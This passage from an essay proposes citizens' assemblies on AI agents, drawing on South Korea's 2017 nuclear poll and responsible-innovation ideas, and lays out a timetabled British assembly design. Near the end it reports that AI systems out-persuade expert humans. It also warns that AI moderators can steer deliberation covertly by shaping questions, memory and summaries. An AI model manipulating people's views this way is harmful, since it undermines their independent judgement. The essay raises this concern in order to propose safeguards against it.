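South Korea offers a more useful precedent. In 2017, the government suspended construction of two nuclear reactors and asked a random sample of citizens whether to resume. At the start, 37% were for resuming, 28% were for stopping and the rest were undecided. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes how participants then received presentations and study materials and attended a three-day session. In the final survey, 59.5% chose to resume. President Moon Jae-in, who had campaigned against the reactors, accepted the result. The process took about three months. The question was simpler than the ones AI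 raises, and a single state-controlled company was building the reactors, but the government had stopped work before asking citizens and had said it would respect their answer.

Another criticism is that these groups disband. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should pay more attention to enduring democratic publics than to temporary panels. A trade union can organise a strike if ministers ignore it, but most members of a panel of 150 strangers would disperse. This is a good reason to give a panel allies in Parliament, but it doesn't justify excluding the panel's members.

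### Judging a technology in advance

A panel on agents would have to judge systems that few people have used. In "Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation" (2013), Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten set out four things innovators should do. Anticipation means asking what could happen, including what nobody intends. Reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions and motives. Inclusion means bringing in people from outside the project, and responsiveness means changing course in response to what they say.

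This approach was tried on a British project studying whether particles in the stratosphere could cool the planet. The researchers planned to test a balloon and a kilometre-long hose by spraying water. Their funder's review panel asked for more work on the social questions first, and the funder postponed the test. The project's leader cancelled it in 2012, partly over a patent application that raised a conflict of interest. The review could affect the project because the funder had the power to delay the test. A frontier AI developer pays for its own research, so someone else would need the power to delay that research.

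Some philosophers object to this sort of forward-looking ethics. Their main complaints are that it repeats the industry's hype, distracts from present harms, and treats a technology's effects as if its design alone determined them. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues in response that anticipation is worthwhile when progress is fast, research can reach the public quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people can still influence them. It also argues that researchers who warned early about biased algorithms helped limit the damage.

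It advises staying within a "technological horizon", the range of futures we can reasonably understand from today's systems and institutions. For agents, these include futures where they stall because they are unreliable, where they match a competent person at a computer, and where they far exceed us. A panel could say which rules it wants in each future, and which it wants in all of them, without predicting which will happen. But faster AI research may bring that horizon uncomfortably close, so the panel's answers would need an expiry date.

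Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), discuss a far longer deliberation. In the "long reflection", humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future it wanted before doing anything irreversible. The economist Robin Hanson objected that preventing everyone from acting early would take a powerful world authority, which might never give up its power. That seems right if the reflection is meant literally, and MacAskill himself doubts that it will happen. The more modest lesson is to keep options open. A panel could allow a two-year trial of agents in tax offices while refusing anything that a later panel couldn't undo. (A pause could also give panels time to meet.)

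### Speed, sponsors, borders and persuasion

Deliberation can be slow. Ireland took about 18 months from the assembly's first weekend on abortion to the referendum. In that time, agents' time horizon would grow 32-fold at its recent pace. But South Korea took only three months. Questions about values also stay relevant longer than questions about capability, since somebody who wants a human to decide on housing benefit probably wants that whether agents can work for a week or a year.

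In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes that AI systems first consult people around the world and produce a draft within months. People would then revise the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly that could replace it.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tested whether AI agents could simulate the citizens, which would be faster still. It used 498 agents built from the survey records of real participants in the Korean poll, but they reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. Another experiment, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), has people rate a process in which an AI agent argues for their views. Even if they like the process, they won't have had the chance to change their own minds, because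 the agent takes part in their place.

Company sponsorship is a more serious problem than slowness. Companies can shape a deliberation without cheating, by asking how agents should serve users and never asking how fast to build them. They can also ignore the answers. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic input, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. That year Anthropic trained a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans, and it gave less biased answers in some areas. Yet a small internal team wrote the company's new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Landemore's plan would rely on these companies' platforms for its first stage, because they can put the same question to hundreds of millions of people in a week. That would give the companies even more influence over the draft.

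A state-funded programme can still have links to AI companies. Gardels mentions approvingly in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* that Tino Cuéllar, a key figure in designing Engaged California, is now Anthropic's head of global affairs. Organisers should publish such links, though this one isn't evidence that the programme favours Anthropic.

A national panel also leaves out most of the people agents affect. Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global assembly independent of both companies and governments in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating benefits a player only if everyone else cooperates too. The players therefore need a way to verify what everyone is doing and a witness all sides trust. A global assembly might become a trusted witness to what people want, but it couldn't inspect a data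 centre, and it is hard to imagine the Chinese or US government accepting its verdict on a rival. International talks could be a starting point. All 193 UN member states had a seat at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and the Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to build citizen deliberation into such talks.

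The newest objection is that AI could steer the deliberation itself. Hackenburg and colleagues found in "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An AI moderator can also influence people without arguing for a position. At a workshop that the Cooperative AI Foundation helped run in July, some participants warned that an AI interviewer decides what to ask, what to remember and how to report it.

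Organisers can limit this by using human moderators, having participants approve any AI summary of their views, and running some groups without AI to see whether their conclusions differ. They can't stop participants from asking a chatbot about the briefing at home, but they could ask afterwards how much each person used one and check whether heavy users' views shifted in a particular direction.

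### A design for Britain

Britain would be a reasonable place to try this, because a parliamentary committee already wants an AI Safety and Security Bill, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly on AI. A first assembly could consider which tasks organisations in Britain may let an AI agent work on for more than a day without a person's approval, and what those organisations owe to the people the agent affects. It would leave out the pace of training, which a British assembly can't settle for American companies, and how to share the gains, which could need a separate assembly.

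| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| January–February 2027 | Parliament's staff write to 20,000 random addresses and draw 120 people, balanced by their views on AI as well as by age, sex, region and education. Supporters and critics of agents agree on the briefing. |
| March–May | The assembly meets for four weekends, questions witnesses and drafts rules. |
| June | Another 1,000 people discuss the drafts in an online deliberative poll, with a control group of the same size. |
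| July | The assembly sees the results, revises its rules and votes. |
| By the end of October | Ministers reply to every recommendation, and the House of Commons votes on those that won two thirds of the assembly. |
| July 2028 | The assembly meets again to review what happened. |

The online poll is needed because 120 people are enough to write good rules but too few to measure opinion well, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a local trial that moved between a large group and a small one. More than 1,200 residents of Camden in London answered a question about social care, 41 of them deliberated on it over three online sessions, and the organisers then took their ideas back to the wider public.

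That trial has a budget of €1 million, which also covers a second council, and the French convention cost more than €5 million. About £6 million therefore seems realistic for the British design. Parliament should pay, and could recover the money through a levy on large AI developers. The developers would have no say over the question, the witnesses or the briefing.

Ministers would also have to keep the decision open while people discuss it, which they failed to do in 2003. They can't suspend every agent in the country, but they can promise not to sign any contracts before October that let agents run for days on benefit or health cases. Agents could become much more capable by then, so the briefing should describe several levels of ability, and the rules should lapse after two years unless Parliament renews them.

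Mr Okafor's household would have about a one in 1,400 chance of getting a letter. Before the assembly decides what people in his position are owed, it should therefore hear from them as witnesses, alongside the engineers and the companies.
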